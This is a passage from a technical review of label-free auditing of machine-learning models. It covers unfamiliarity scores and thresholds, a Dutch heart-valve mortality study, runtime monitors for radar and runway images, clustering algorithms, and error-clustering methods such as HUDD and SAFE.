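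Moving the threshold can greatly change what the auditor has to sort through. In the earlier example, 95,000 of the 100,000 deployment inputs resemble the development data. A threshold at the 90th percentile would flag about 9,500 of these familiar inputs, nearly twice as many as the 5,000 inputs in clusters A, B and C. If the model is wrong on the flagged familiar inputs at its usual rate of 2%, about 5% of all flagged inputs will be errors. A threshold at the 99th percentile would flag only about 950 familiar inputs, and the error rate among all flagged inputs would rise to almost 10%, provided that A, B and C all remain above the threshold. They might not, because raising the threshold first removes clusters that differ only slightly from the development data, however high their error rates. An auditor who plans to cluster the flagged inputs can use a fairly low threshold, because the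 extra familiar inputs take computing time but don't need labels.

A single threshold also treats every part of the development data as equally spread out. For each cluster of training images, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured the distance from the centre within which 95% of its members fall. This distance was almost 2.5 times as large for the widest cluster as for the tightest. A single threshold will therefore flag ordinary members of wide clusters and let through odd inputs near tight ones. Setting a threshold for each cluster corrects this, but small clusters have few examples from which to calculate a percentile. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues compared combinations of training methods, distances, clusterings and thresholds, no combination was best on every dataset.

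### Unfamiliar patients at five Dutch hospitals

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested an unfamiliarity score on patient records from the Netherlands Heart Registration, which collects data on heart procedures from all Dutch hospitals. Its records of transcatheter aortic valve implantation, a way of treating a narrowed heart valve without conventional open surgery, cover 23,418 patients at 16 centres between 2013 and 2023. The study used the five hospitals with the most patients, 10,693 in all. The task was to predict death within 30 days, which occurred in 3.3% of these patients.

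Each of the five hospitals served once as the external site, and the other four supplied the development data. A logistic regression model was trained on 80% of the development patients. Testing it on the other 20% gave an internal result, and testing it on the left-out hospital's patients gave an external one. An autoencoder scored each external patient, and those who scored above the 90th percentile of the development scores counted as unfamiliar.

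The measure of performance was the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of death and y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the model gives a patient a 3% chance of dying, the squared error is 0.0009 if the patient survives and 0.94 if the patient dies. Like the error rate, and unlike AUC, the Brier score for all patients is exactly the average of the scores for separate groups, weighted by group size.

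The Brier score was markedly worse among unfamiliar patients than among familiar ones at all five hospitals. The researchers also divided each hospital's patients into tenths, from most to least familiar. The score tended to worsen with unfamiliarity at every hospital, most clearly at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4. At Hospital 4 it worsened gradually, then sharply in the least familiar tenth.

Part of this pattern may come from the Brier score itself. A model that correctly gives everyone in a group a 3% risk has a Brier score of 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. A model that correctly gives everyone a 6% risk scores about 0.056. If unfamiliar patients are sicker, their Brier score will be worse even if the model estimates their risk just as accurately. AUC also differed between the groups, and it does not depend on the death rate in this way. The tenths are also small. Hospital 5 had 1,672 patients and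 about 45 deaths, so a typical tenth contains four or five deaths.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues then asked how much of the gap between internal and external results came from the mix of patients. They weighted each external patient by the patient's similarity to the development data divided by their similarity to the external hospital's own data, so patients typical of the development hospitals counted for more. Before weighting, the model seemed to do worse at Hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5 than in internal testing. Weighting shrank or removed the gap at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so the results that had made the model look unreliable there mostly reflected a different mix of patients.

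Most of the gap remained at Hospital 5. Its surgeons reached the heart through the artery in the thigh in 56% of cases, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. Its death rate was 2.7%, compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals, and weighting raised it only to 2.8%. Patients with similar records may therefore have had a different chance of dying there than at the other hospitals. If so, the relation between input and answer was different at Hospital 5, and weighting the inputs cannot correct for that.

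The right response depends on where the model will be used. For Hospital 4, the researchers conclude that a model with a poor external result can still serve the hospitals that supplied its data, as long as it withholds predictions for very unfamiliar patients. If the external hospital wants to use the model, the response depends on how many of its patients are unfamiliar. Withholding predictions would be practical at Hospitals 2 and 3, which had few such patients. The researchers recommend adapting the model for Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where a substantial share of patients were unfamiliar.

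The study splits patients by a single score, reconstruction error, and does not cluster them. A patient treated through an unusual artery and a patient with an unusual combination of kidney and lung disease can have the same reconstruction error, and both then count towards one Brier score for "unfamiliar" patients. The model might predict well for one kind and badly for the other, and anyone adapting it for Hospital 5 would need to know which.

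### Whether unfamiliar inputs are more often wrong

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a warning system by whether it catches a model's errors, because unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for error. They add that the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is partly a matter of choice. When they moderately brightened a set of test photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell by about 13% but stayed above 80%, and it is unclear whether such photographs should count as unfamiliar.

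To see how well unfamiliarity stands in for error, researchers simulated a perfect detector, which flags every unfamiliar input and no familiar ones. No real score achieves this, but they could simulate it because they had added the unfamiliar inputs themselves. They paired each of three collections of ordinary images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones and tested two networks on every pairing, for 54 scenarios in total. The unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained tiny changes designed to fool the network. When they showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median scenario, because those errors were on familiar images. With the other kinds of unfamiliar image, it missed a larger share of errors and also flagged many images that the network got right.

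The 7% probably understates the problem for an auditor, because that figure depends on how many unfamiliar inputs the experimenter adds. In the running example, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag clusters A, B and C and miss the 77% of errors that fall on familiar inputs. It would still be useful, because the flagged inputs have an error rate of 11.4%, nearly six times the rate on familiar inputs. But the 11.4% is an average over clusters with error rates of 4%, 10% and 60%, and the score alone cannot separate these clusters.

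Rainey and colleagues have since tested the link on radar images. They trained 50 copies of a network to recognise ten types of object in simulated images with heavy random noise added, and examined four of them closely. The table gives results for simulated images without the added noise and for real radar measurements of the same types of object. The error rates are calculated from the accuracies they report.

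| Images | Network | Share flagged | Error rate, not flagged | Error rate, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | A | 66% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Simulated | B | 92% | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| Simulated | C | 48% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Simulated | D | 91% | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| Measured | A | 30% | 23.7% | 47.8% |
| Measured | B | 30% | 15.3% | 31.4% |
| Measured | C | 16% | 17.2% | 27.7% |
| Measured | D | 32% | 8.3% | 22.2% |

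Among the measured images, the networks were wrong 1.6 to 2.7 times as often on flagged images as on the rest. Among the simulated images, flagging was a much weaker sign of error, and network B was wrong half as often on flagged images as on the rest. Every network flagged a far larger share of the simulated images than of the measured ones but made fewer errors on them. An auditor who had to choose between the two batches and labelled the more unfamiliar one first would have picked the one with fewer errors. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the score is not a good proxy for performance. That is right for comparisons between datasets, but their own figures suggest it is too pessimistic for ranking inputs within the measured set. Kim and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on ordinary test images fell as surprise rose.

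The score was much less informative in a test on aircraft landing images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to locate runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of runways it had never seen. Their unfamiliarity check measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of visual detail and number of edges, without using a representation, and flagged the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training data. By the rates they report, it flagged 19% of the images, and the network was wrong on 21% of those, compared with 20% of the rest. Labelling only flagged images would therefore have found errors at about the same rate as labelling images at random.

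Another monitor compared the values inside the network just before its output with those recorded during correct detections. It flagged 11% of the images, and the network was wrong on 38% of those flagged. The result reversed when the researchers damaged the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong 82% of the time, and the check on image properties flagged every image while the internal monitor flagged only about 13%. In thick artificial fog, however, the image check flagged 95% of the images, and the network was right on 70% of those. Under medium frosted blur, the image check did worse than chance, as the network was wrong on 31% of the flagged images and 41% of the others.

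Such results support using separate scores for unfamiliarity and likely error. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a model's answer only if the input passes a threshold on each score. The usual measure of likely error is the model's confidence. Two thresholds worked better than one on a standard set of image benchmarks. The unfamiliarity score helped a good deal when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, such as handwritten digits for a model trained on photographs of objects. It added little when they were similar, such as photographs of other kinds of object. The test counts every accepted unfamiliar image as a mistake. That is correct for images of new classes, because the model has no label for them, but the test does not show how often a model fails on unfamiliar examples of the classes it was trained on.

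One recent result outside image recognition looks much stronger, but it rests on only five cases. *OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) describes a system that predicts how fast a language model will run on a given set of computer chips. Its predictions were off by about 6% within the range of conditions measured and by 24–46% outside it. Its check for unfamiliar requests flagged all five cases outside the range, four of which involved the same language model with longer texts or more simultaneous users. Balamurugan and Bush say that five cases illustrate a kind of failure but cannot give its rate. The error also varied widely among models missing from the data. In a separate test that left out one family of language models at a time, it was 11–19% for families related to those that remained and 29–126% for families with a new architecture.

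## Grouping unfamiliar inputs before any are labelled

Clustering can separate groups that an unfamiliarity score lumps together, such as A, B and C in the running example. The auditor can do this before getting any labels, because clustering needs only the inputs' representations and, in some methods, the model's outputs. The auditor has to choose the inputs, the representation and the clustering algorithm.

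### Flagged inputs only, or all of them

Clustering only the inputs above the unfamiliarity threshold makes small groups much easier to find. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, the auditor in the example has 5,950 flagged inputs, and the 500 from C make up 8% of them, enough to fill one of 12 equal clusters. If the auditor divided all 100,000 inputs into 12 equal clusters, the one containing C would also include about 7,800 familiar inputs, and its error rate would be only 5.5%. The auditor would need about 200 equal clusters to isolate C.

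When a score selects which inputs to cluster, any unfamiliar inputs it misses are left out. Uhlemeyer, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2022), in *Towards Unsupervised Open World Semantic Segmentation*, looked for unknown objects in street photographs. In one experiment, their network had learned to mark roads, cars and other parts of a scene, but not people. A second model estimated how well the network had marked each region, and only regions with low estimates were clustered. The network often marked people as part of the road behind them, and the second model did not flag these regions, so the people in them were never clustered. A score threshold can also exclude some members of a group, which makes the group look smaller than it is.

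Clustering all the inputs keeps groups whole and includes familiar groups, such as the chest X-rays on which the heart model was only 61% accurate. The auditor can then rank the clusters by average unfamiliarity, but a small unfamiliar group barely changes the average of a large cluster. The share of members above the threshold is more sensitive. In the large cluster that contains C, about 7% of members would be above it, compared with 1% in a wholly familiar cluster.

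*SHRUG-FM* clusters the development data into 64 groups and scores each new satellite image by its distance from the nearest group's centre. The centres take little space to store and are easy to share, but the method does not group the new images. With a small labelling budget, it is usually better to cluster the flagged inputs and spend some labels on a random sample of the rest.

### The model's own representation or another network's

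*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that methods for finding weak groups most often use the output of the audited model's second-to-last layer. This layer is appealing because the model treats inputs that are close together there similarly. As with the white dogs, though, the layer may have lost the distinction that matters. In the most extreme case, called neural collapse, long training brings the representations of all training examples with the same label almost to a single point.

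The loss is not always complete. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) showed this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* with a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They merged the classes into five pairs, such as cats with ships and deer with trucks, and trained a network on the five merged labels until its representations had collapsed into five clusters. Each cluster still had two parts matching the original classes. The researchers split every cluster in two with k-means and trained a simple classifier on the resulting ten groups. It was 93% accurate on the original ten classes, almost as good as a network trained on the true labels. The test was easy, though. Cats differ from ships much more than a subtle fracture differs from an obvious one, the two classes in each pair were equally common, and the researchers knew there were exactly two groups to find.

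A direct comparison favours representing inputs with a separate, general-purpose network rather than the audited model. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 test cases, each with a known group on which a model did badly. They kept the grouping algorithm fixed, varied the representation, and measured what fraction of the algorithm's ten highest-ranked inputs for each group belonged to it. On everyday photographs, two general-purpose image networks, one of them CLIP, beat the audited model's last layer by nearly 15 percentage points.

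The difference was much smaller when the model had learned a shortcut, probably because a model that relies on a feature such as colour has to represent it. This is less reassuring for an auditor without labels, because Domino's algorithm also used the correct labels, which distinguish white dogs from white cats even if the representations do not.

It is less clear whether the separate network should specialise in the auditor's field. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays with simulated model errors, a network trained on medical images and reports scored 0.765, against 0.695 for the best general image network. But *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the team that studied the heart model, found that a biomedical version of CLIP exposed about the same differences in accuracy as the original CLIP.

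The way a network was trained also affects how distinct its clusters are. Contrastive training pulls some representations together and pushes others apart. The supervised kind pulls together pictures with the same label, while the self-supervised kind uses no labels and pulls together only altered copies of the same picture. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues compared the two using a measure of separation,

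separation = (b − w) / max(b, w)

where w is the typical distance between members of a cluster and b is the typical distance to members of the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and negative for overlapping ones. Supervised contrastive training gave well-separated clusters, and self-supervised training gave mostly overlapping ones. Ordinary training on labels, which is much cheaper, also gave reasonably distinct clusters. When k-means divided the supervised representations into ten clusters, about 90% of a typical cluster belonged to a single class.

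An auditor should be careful with this result, because the clusters that separated well were the classes themselves. The auditor already knows which class the model assigned to each input and is looking for groups within the classes or outside all of them. The result is also weak evidence about CLIP, whose contrastive training matched pictures with captions, which contain much more information than altered copies of the pictures.

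A method can also combine a general-purpose representation with the audited model's predictions. In the 2025 study, Bissoto and colleagues adapted Domino to work without correct answers. How well an input fits a group depends on the product

P(z | group) × P(ŷ | group)^γ

where z is the input's CLIP representation, ŷ is the audited model's prediction, and γ sets how much the prediction counts. On 68,496 test images of skin lesions, this method found a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones on which the model was only 5% accurate. The model must therefore have called at least 680 or so of the harmless lesions malignant. The group was about 1% of the test set. However, the researchers chose γ by checking the groups against recorded attributes such as lesion size and colour. An auditor without such records would have to choose it on the development data.

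A representation usually needs shortening before clustering, whatever its source, because distances between very long lists of numbers tend to become nearly equal. Uhlemeyer and colleagues reduced 1,920 numbers to 50 by keeping the directions in which the data varied most, and then to two with t-SNE, a technique for drawing maps of complex data. These maps can distort the data, so clusters that appear only on the map may not be real.

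### Three kinds of clustering algorithm

For k-means, the auditor chooses the number of clusters, K. The algorithm picks K starting centres, often at random, and assigns each input to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members, reassigns the inputs, and repeats these steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the total squared distance between inputs and their centres, or leaves it the same.

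Every input has to join a cluster, so a few strange ones can spoil the grouping. Suppose that each representation is a single number and the inputs are at 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 30. There seem to be two groups and a stray. The algorithm tries to minimise the total squared distance. With K = 2, the lowest possible total is 70, which comes from giving the stray its own cluster and merging the two groups. Keeping 1, 2 and 3 together and adding the stray to 9 and 10 gives about 283.

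A Gaussian mixture treats the data as a blend of K bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, width and share of the inputs. Fitting starts with a guess at these values. It then alternates between calculating the probability that each input came from each cloud and using those probabilities as weights to recalculate every cloud's centre, width and share. Unlike k-means, a mixture can fit a wide cluster next to a tight one. A stray input still gets assigned to its most probable cloud, but it is improbable under all of them, so the auditor can identify it and set it aside.

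The auditor can choose K for a mixture with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

where p is the number of quantities the mixture has to estimate, n is the number of inputs and L is how probable the data are under the fitted mixture. Lower is better, and the first term penalises extra clusters. The criterion measures how well the mixture describes the data, so the K it favours may be far too large for a labelling budget. Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 clusters, and the criterion chose 128 every time. As this was the largest number on offer, the true minimum may be higher still.

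DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, does not need K. The auditor sets a radius ε and a minimum count m. An input is a core point if at least m inputs, including itself, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other join the same cluster. A non-core input within ε of a core point is a border point and joins that core point's cluster. All other inputs are noise and belong to no cluster. With ε = 1.5 and m = 2, the six inputs above form the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {9, 10}, and 30 is noise.

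Researchers often choose DBSCAN when they don't know how many kinds of input to expect. *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* (2022) uses it to group unknown objects for this reason, and because it keeps outliers out of the clusters. *FlowXpert* (2025), which classifies internet traffic, uses it instead of k-means because it does not force atypical inputs into a group. But the number of clusters depends on the radius ε and the minimum number of neighbours m, and a single radius cannot suit both a dense group and a sparse one.

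HDBSCAN addresses this by considering all radii. As the radius shrinks, large clusters split into smaller ones, and inputs in sparse areas drop out. The algorithm records these splits as a tree and selects clusters from it. The auditor sets the minimum cluster size and chooses one of two selection rules. "Excess of mass" favours clusters that persist over a long range of radii, while "leaf" takes the smallest clusters, at the ends of the branches.

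### Inputs left outside every cluster

HDBSCAN can leave only a small share of items unclustered. *One note in three* (2026), an assessment of software that writes up medical consultations, used it to group 618 verified findings. This produced 17 clusters and left 55 findings (9%) unclustered. The assessment used a minimum cluster size of 10 and the excess-of-mass rule.

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, had much more trouble when they applied HDBSCAN to the representations of a network that decodes radio signals. With the settings recommended in earlier work, the leaf rule and a minimum size of five, HDBSCAN left between 59% and 97% of signals unclustered, and the share grew as they added data. On everyday photographs, the share was 73–95%. The excess-of-mass rule reduced it, but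 when they tuned the settings to leave as few signals unclustered as possible, nearly all the signals fell into one cluster, and two standard measures of cluster quality were close to zero.

The likely reason is that the signals had no separate groups. Their representations formed a continuous band, ordered mainly by signal-to-noise ratio. In such a case, an auditor would do better to divide the inputs into ranges of signal quality than to keep adjusting the algorithm.

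Tuononen and colleagues also checked how many new signals would fall inside clusters formed from training signals. The standard way of preparing the representations placed 91.8% of familiar test signals in a cluster, along with 15.6% of unfamiliar ones, which had far longer echoes than any in training. The researchers' revised method placed only two of the unfamiliar signals, but it also placed fewer of the familiar ones (79.0%). The comparison covers only one kind of unfamiliar signal. It also shows that most unfamiliar inputs will fall outside clusters built from development data, so the auditor has to cluster those inputs again to find out what kinds there are.

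Inputs that a clustering algorithm leaves unassigned should not count as a cluster of their own. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) compared six clustering algorithms for one step of a method for detecting unfamiliar images. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered, except that results with DBSCAN were about 4% worse. The researchers had put the images DBSCAN left unassigned into one extra cluster, though these could be far apart and have nothing in common. An auditor can still treat unassigned inputs as one group when estimating the overall error rate, but a high error rate among them would not point to a common cause. The auditor can rerun the algorithm on them with looser settings, or add each one to the nearest cluster if it is close enough, and sample the rest at random.

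### Groups defined by a readable rule

The clusters described so far are lists of members, so somebody has to work out what the members share. Descriptive Space Partitioning, which Lakkaraju and colleagues developed for the first stage of their search, gives every group a rule that a person can read. It groups inputs that have similar features and similar confidence scores. The auditor needs only the model's answers and confidence scores, not its layers or training data.

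A standard data-mining algorithm first lists combinations of features that occur often. For product reviews, one such rule might be "contains *plot* and does not contain *battery*". Each candidate rule q has a cost:

g(q) = λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃ − λ₄g₄ + λ₅g₅

The term g₁ is the total distance between the features of the inputs that fit the rule and their average, and g₂ is their total distance from the averages of the other rules' groups. The terms g₃ and g₄ are the same quantities for confidence scores, g₅ is the length of the rule, and the λs are weights. The weighted total is low for a short rule that describes inputs similar to one another and different from the rest. At each step, the algorithm picks the rule that covers the most uncovered inputs relative to its weighted total, and it stops when every input is covered. An input that fits several chosen rules goes to the group with the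 nearest average.

Errors were more concentrated in these groups than in k-means clusters on all four of Lakkaraju and colleagues' datasets, by the entropy measure described earlier. The k-means versions that used only features or only confidence did much worse. The drawback of guaranteed coverage is that odd inputs must join some group, as they do in k-means. The rules are also only as readable as the features. Rules based on words are clear, and for images the researchers used small patches of the picture, but an auditor would learn nothing from a rule about the 212th number in a neural network's representation.

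### Error rates borrowed from labelled data

An auditor with no deployment labels may still have labelled development data. If some of those examples fall in a cluster, the model's errors on them give a rough idea of how it will do there. Sanad and colleagues tested this approach on a model that predicts how many instructions a processor will carry out per second. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the representations of the training examples and recorded the 90th percentile of the model's percentage error in each cluster. For each new input, they used the figure from its most probable cluster as an error bound.

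They also mapped 16 programs across 32 clusters, showing what share of each program's activity fell in each cluster and how large the model's errors were there. Some programs had over 86% of their activity in a single cluster with low errors, and their average error was below 0.3%. One program, a simulation of ocean currents, was spread across many clusters and had an average error of 1.65%. An auditor can learn more from such a map than from a list of programs ranked by error, because the map also shows which part of a program's activity causes the errors.

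To test the cluster bounds, the researchers left one program at a time out of the training data. On one type of processor core, the true value fell within the bound for 96% of inputs, and the average bound was 2.87%. A single bound for all inputs, set at the largest training error, held for 99% of inputs but was 20.28% wide. A single bound at the 90th percentile held for only 47%. When the data included a second type of core, the cluster bounds held for fewer than half the inputs of one program, which probably behaved unusually on that core.

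A cluster with no training examples correctly gets an infinite bound, because nothing is known about the model's errors there. The main limit for unfamiliar inputs is that a new input far from all the training data is still assigned the bound of its most probable cluster, even if it has little in common with that cluster. An auditor can use development errors to decide which familiar clusters to examine, but needs new labels for a cluster made up almost entirely of unfamiliar inputs.

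### Checking clusters without labels

A clustering algorithm will usually return clusters even if the data contain no real groups. An easy way to test the clusters is to run the algorithm several times. With k-means or a mixture model, the auditor can change the random seed, which sets the starting centres, and record how often each pair of inputs ends up together. DBSCAN and HDBSCAN have no random start, so the auditor can leave out a different tenth of the inputs each time. Pairs that stay together in nearly every run belong to a stable cluster.

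*Scalable Posterior Uncertainty for Flexible Density-Based Clustering* (2026) describes a more thorough version. The researchers estimated how densely the data filled each region, generated 500 plausible variations of that estimate and clustered the data under each one. This gave a range for the number of clusters and showed which pairs of inputs rarely stayed in the same cluster. With 5,000 handwritten 3s and 8s for training and 1,000 more for testing, the process took under four and a half minutes on one graphics card.

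A stable cluster can still be useless for an audit. If dark and bright photographs separate in every run but the model handles both equally well, the division won't help find errors. Compactness scores have a similar weakness. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (2025) tested whether measures such as the average distance from a cluster's centre could show, without labels, how good the cluster was. Based on the results, the researchers suggested more sophisticated filters, perhaps combining several measures.

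Cluster size determines whether the auditor can learn anything from the labels. Suppose the auditor divides the 5,950 flagged inputs into equal clusters and splits 400 labels evenly among them. For the table, also assume that the inputs from C stay together as far as the cluster size allows, and that any other inputs in the same cluster are a typical mixture of the rest.

| Number of clusters | Inputs in each | Error rate where C falls | Labels for each | Margin of error |
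|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,975 | 14% | 200 | ±5 points |
| 4 | 1,488 | 24% | 100 | ±8 points |
| 12 | 496 | 60% | 33 | ±17 points |
| 40 | 149 | 60% | 10 | ±30 points |
| 119 | 50 | 60% | 3 | too few labels |

With two clusters, the estimate is fairly precise, but it covers a large group of inputs mostly unrelated to the problem, so the model seems only moderately worse there. With 119 clusters, C is split into about ten pieces with three labels each. If two of the three labelled inputs in a piece are errors, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 99%. Twelve clusters work best here, but only because C contains about a twelfth of the flagged inputs, which the auditor could not know beforehand. An auditor can reasonably start by deciding how many labels a useful estimate requires, perhaps 30, and dividing the budget by that number to get the number of clusters.

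Making too many clusters is easier to correct than making too few, because an auditor can merge similar clusters before labelling. *ClusterMine* (2025), a method for detecting unfamiliar images, starts with more clusters than the expected number of classes. It uses CLIP to suggest a name for every image, gives each cluster the most common name among its images, and lets several clusters share a name. An auditor could merge clusters with the same name, but this would also undo a useful split between cars photographed from outside and from inside if CLIP called both "car".

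For this reason, a person should look at samples from each cluster before merging or labelling anything. This takes much less time than labelling, since someone can notice that 20 X-rays all show a metal plate without diagnosing any of them. In *One note in three*, a language model named and described each cluster from the 20 findings nearest its centre. Those are the most typical members, so they can make a mixed cluster look uniform. A random sample of 20 is a better test, but it still has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of missing a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the cluster.

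## Grouping inputs when some errors are already known

Once some inputs have labels, the auditor knows which of the model's answers to them were wrong and can use that knowledge to form the groups. The labels may come from the developers' test data or from a first round of labelling in deployment. Sometimes they become available later, as when a hospital learns within 30 days whether a patient survived a heart procedure.

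Some methods cluster only the model's errors and treat each cluster as one underlying fault. Others use all the labelled inputs and look for groups of similar inputs that the model often gets wrong. A cluster of errors alone doesn't give an error rate, because it leaves out similar inputs the model got right. For example, 50 misread X-rays that all show a metal plate might come from a set of 60 such X-rays or a set of 5,000. In the second case the model misreads only 1% of X-rays with metal plates, but the errors alone would not show this.

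### Clustering only the errors

In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) worked with a supplier of in-car sensors to develop HUDD, a method that groups misread images by which parts of the network contributed most to the answer. The idea is that the network relies on the same neurons when it misreads images for the same reason.

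HUDD starts with the network's score for its chosen answer and works backwards. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons in the previous layer, those two get 7.5 and 2.5. Repeating this through the network gives a heatmap for each layer, with one relevance value per neuron. HUDD then scales the values to between 0 and 1 and measures the straight-line distance between each pair of heatmaps.

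HUDD then applies agglomerative clustering, which starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that increase within-cluster variance the least when combined. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which adding more would hardly make them tighter. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and tries to work out what they share.

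One of the networks classified a driver's gaze into eight directions. In some of its error clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. Another cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no category. The network gave these images several different wrong answers, so grouping the errors by answer would have separated them. Retraining with the same eight categories could not have corrected these errors.

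HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which a company that bought its model may not have. In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) replaced the heatmaps with representations from a separate network trained on everyday photographs. Their method, SAFE, shortens each representation from 512 numbers to 256 and clusters the results with DBSCAN. It sorts the distances between nearest neighbours from smallest to largest and sets DBSCAN's radius to the distance where they begin to rise sharply.

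Both methods were tried on the same six tasks, most related to driving. The table is based on the assumption that an engineer inspects five images per cluster. Attaoui and colleagues checked this number in a small trial with doctoral students. SAFE's figures are medians over repeated runs, except those for facial landmarks.

| Task | Errors given to HUDD | HUDD clusters | Share inspected | SAFE clusters | Share inspected |
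|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 25 | 2.2% |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 26 | 26.2% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 24 | 8.0% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | 64 | 20.5% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | 2 | 1.2% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | 9 | 1.9% |

With either method, the engineer can skip most of the images. But inspecting a small share of them doesn't by itself make a method good, since a method that put every error into one cluster would require only five images. For eyeglasses, HUDD found 14 clusters and SAFE found two, so the number of clusters can hardly equal the number of faults in the network.

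Simulated images allowed a better test, because the simulator records values such as the angle of the head and the position of the pupil. The researchers listed values likely to cause errors, such as a head turned fully to one side, and checked how many of them had a cluster concentrated nearby. SAFE covered a median of 92% of these values for gaze direction, 64% for closed eyes and 80% for head pose. HUDD covered 71%, 50% and 60%.

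The head-pose result is the least convincing of these. That network was wrong on 56% of its test images, so clusters of its errors may look much like clusters of all its images. A cluster of heads turned to the right shows that the images are alike, but neither method compares the error rate on those heads with the rate on others, which would be necessary to show that turning right causes errors.

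SAFE can also discard the rare failures that are most important to find in an audit. In one example, the model misread ten images that showed an eye in an unusual position. DBSCAN groups these images into a cluster if its minimum number of points is ten or lower. Otherwise, it usually discards them as noise.

Both methods need many errors to start from, and the smallest collection in the table has 506. At the running example's error rate of 2.47%, an auditor would need to label about 20,500 random deployment inputs to collect that many, so clustering only errors is more practical for developers with a large test set.

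### What a tight cluster proves

If each cluster of errors counts as one fault, the number of faults a model appears to have depends on the clustering method. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, which compares 15 ways of choosing inputs to label, partly by the number of faults each exposes. To count the faults, they had to choose a network to produce representations of the inputs, a technique to reduce their dimensions and an algorithm to cluster them.

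They rated each combination by the average of two scores, each ranging from −1 to 1. The silhouette score applies the separation formula from the previous section to every input and averages the results. An input whose average distance is 2 to the rest of its cluster and 10 to the nearest other cluster scores (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. Density-based clustering validation (DBCV) compares the sparsest stretch inside a cluster with the gap to the nearest other cluster. A long, curved cluster can score well on DBCV but badly on the silhouette because its two ends are far apart.

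The best combination for both Android apps and film reviews used UMAP and DBSCAN. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together when it shortens representations, but it may distort longer distances. The other rows show the results of changing one step. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

| Combination | Android apps | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP and DBSCAN | 0.87 | 0.92 |
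| PCA instead of UMAP | −0.21 | 0.13 |
| HDBSCAN instead of DBSCAN | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Agglomerative clustering instead of DBSCAN | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| K-means instead of DBSCAN | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| Next-best network for representations | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Zhang and colleagues fixed UMAP and DBSCAN while choosing the network, then varied the other steps in turn, so they did not test some combinations, such as PCA with k-means. For two image collections, they used a combination from an earlier study, which scored 0.69 and 0.47.

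The second row of the table is a good reason to interpret the first cautiously. Replacing PCA with UMAP raised the score for Android apps from −0.21 to 0.87, although the errors and their original representations stayed the same. UMAP tends to draw neighbours into clumps, which improves both scores because they measure how compact and separate the clusters are. Neither score indicates why the model was wrong.

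A high silhouette score can be misleading. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) clustered 289 pictures of military vehicles, cropped from three videos filmed in Ukraine, and got a score of 0.83, but the clusters corresponded to the videos. The model was 44% accurate on the worst cluster, which came almost entirely from one poor-quality video, so calculating the accuracy for each video would have revealed the same weakness.

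In another test, they damaged photographs of dogs in five ways. The silhouette score was even higher, at 0.87, but there were only three clusters. One combined artificial rain with artificial snow, which is reasonable enough. Another combined motion blur with pictures with a section blacked out, though these problems call for different remedies.

Zhang and colleagues offer two arguments that their clusters represent faults. First, they plotted the shortened representations of errors from one good cluster and one poor one, and the good cluster looked more uniform. This argument is nearly circular, because the algorithm had grouped the errors by those same representations. They also found stronger evidence: retraining the model on part of a cluster helped with the rest of that cluster far more than with other clusters.

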